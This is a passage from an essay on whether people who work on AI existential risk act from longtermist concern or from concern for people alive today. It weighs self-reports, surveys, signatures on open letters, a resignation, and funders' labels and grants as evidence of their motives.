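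The test also can't show that someone is motivated by present people alone. A researcher who would carry on might be motivated by the sixteen future people for each living one. To rule that out, we could ask whether she would do the work if no more children were ever going to be born. But if Scheffler is right, that news would make people lose enthusiasm for almost everything, so a researcher might say no out of despair.

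It would also help to ask someone who works on existential risk the opposite question, whether she would still work on preventing the disaster if it could not happen until 2500, when everyone alive today will be dead. If she would, and would also do her present job if it protected only people alive today, she has two sufficient reasons, so it would be a mistake to look for the one that really motivates her.

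The 2023 supplement to the Effective Altruism Survey included a question about whether people would have got involved in effective altruism if the movement had supported different causes. But people join movements for friends and ideas as well as causes, so we can't infer from their answers whose lives they had in mind when they chose their work.

### Why self-reports can mislead

People adjust what they say to their audience, sometimes without noticing. One person in the field recalled two conversations with people he expected to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI within ten years. He noticed afterwards that he had given lower probabilities than he usually did, though he had not meant to. People may adjust their stated motives in the same way, for example by mentioning their children to a journalist and future generations to a philosopher.

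Working in the field can also shape people's beliefs. Lifland suspected that high estimates of how much AI safety research achieves might help researchers stay motivated. A researcher who took the job for longtermist reasons may come to believe that it is also the cheapest way to save living people, because that makes the job easier to defend. She would be sincere in saying that she does not need longtermism to justify it, but we would learn little about why she started.

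Surveys also miss people who have left. Among people dissatisfied with effective altruism, 16% complained of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. If such people leave, the movement will look more longtermist each year even if nobody in it changes their mind.

The survey's results also depend on how participants were recruited. Berg and colleagues found them through online posts and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. One participant said he filled in the survey mainly to get the money to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of funds, and was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher. He also calculated from the published data that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The result therefore depends on who counts as a researcher, even for a question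 that respondents were asked directly.

### What people will sign

Public statements are easier to find than private reasons, but people write these statements to attract signatures. In the extinction statement of May 2023, signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say when extinction might happen, or whether it would be bad because of the deaths or the lost future, so a longtermist and somebody who cared only about her own children could both sign.

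Who signs a statement also depends on what it proposes. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* explains that the 2023 extinction statement emphasised existential risk but did not call for restrictions. An earlier letter that year called for a pause, and Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who supported it. An executive who signed only the extinction statement may have feared extinction just as much when the pause letter came out, but not wanted to stop work.

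Later campaigns drew wider support. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported it. Their signatures do not show their reasons, which may have included fear for their jobs, their lives or their descendants.

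Employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but did not mention extinction or future generations. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed the statement, according to Fortune (2026).

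Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" in the statement had two meanings. He suspected that ordinary readers would think of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, while many signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, who supports the statement, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". The ambiguity let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger, and thezvi thought it was the right choice because a more explicit text would have lost signatures.

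Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was among those who signed. He commented publicly that AI was progressing very fast and that it was obviously good to have the option of coordinating a change of pace. He gives more weight to living people than to distant generations, but we know this only because he explained his ethics elsewhere.

Other signatories said a little more about their motives. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who posts as viemccoy looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy shared with many superintelligences, and promised in the same comment to stand with people who want to eliminate death and disease. This person seems to care about both the far future and people alive today, and may never have had to decide which matters more.

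akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and only 70 had explained themselves in a public comment. By one count based on LinkedIn figures, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The comments come from people willing to speak publicly about their employers' industry, who may differ from their silent colleagues.

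Giving up a job is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter. Fortune reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. The researcher left a sought-after position, so the belief in the danger was probably sincere. But the resignation doesn't show whether the researcher was thinking mainly of people alive now, because a longtermist would have had at least as much reason to leave.

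### What funders call their work, and what they pay for

Organisations also choose their words for an audience. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may pose "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". A risk to civilisation could mean the deaths of the people living in it or the loss of everything it might become.

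Funders have also changed their labels. Open Philanthropy used to describe much of its work on AI and pandemics as longtermist, and later moved it under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks". The foundation may have come to care less about the far future, or it may equally have wanted a name that more people like and understand, since "longtermism" does badly in tests with the public. A new heading can also attract staff and partners who never accepted the old one, which would change the mix of motives even if nobody changed their mind.

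Grants are better evidence of motives than names are. If a funder pays for refuges that would save almost nobody alive today, it is almost certainly counting future people. If it turns down refuges and pays for vaccines against ordinary pandemics, it may be counting mainly the living. Most AI safety grants don't show which motive a funder has, because both kinds of funder have reason to make them.

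Linch, who proposed the fund that Lifland used in his estimates, was unusually open in saying that his figures assumed donors with longtermist goals, who would not prefer a malaria charity under any realistic estimate of the risks. He was also enthusiastic about projects that would help civilisation recover but would not save most people alive at the time, which fits a longtermist motive.
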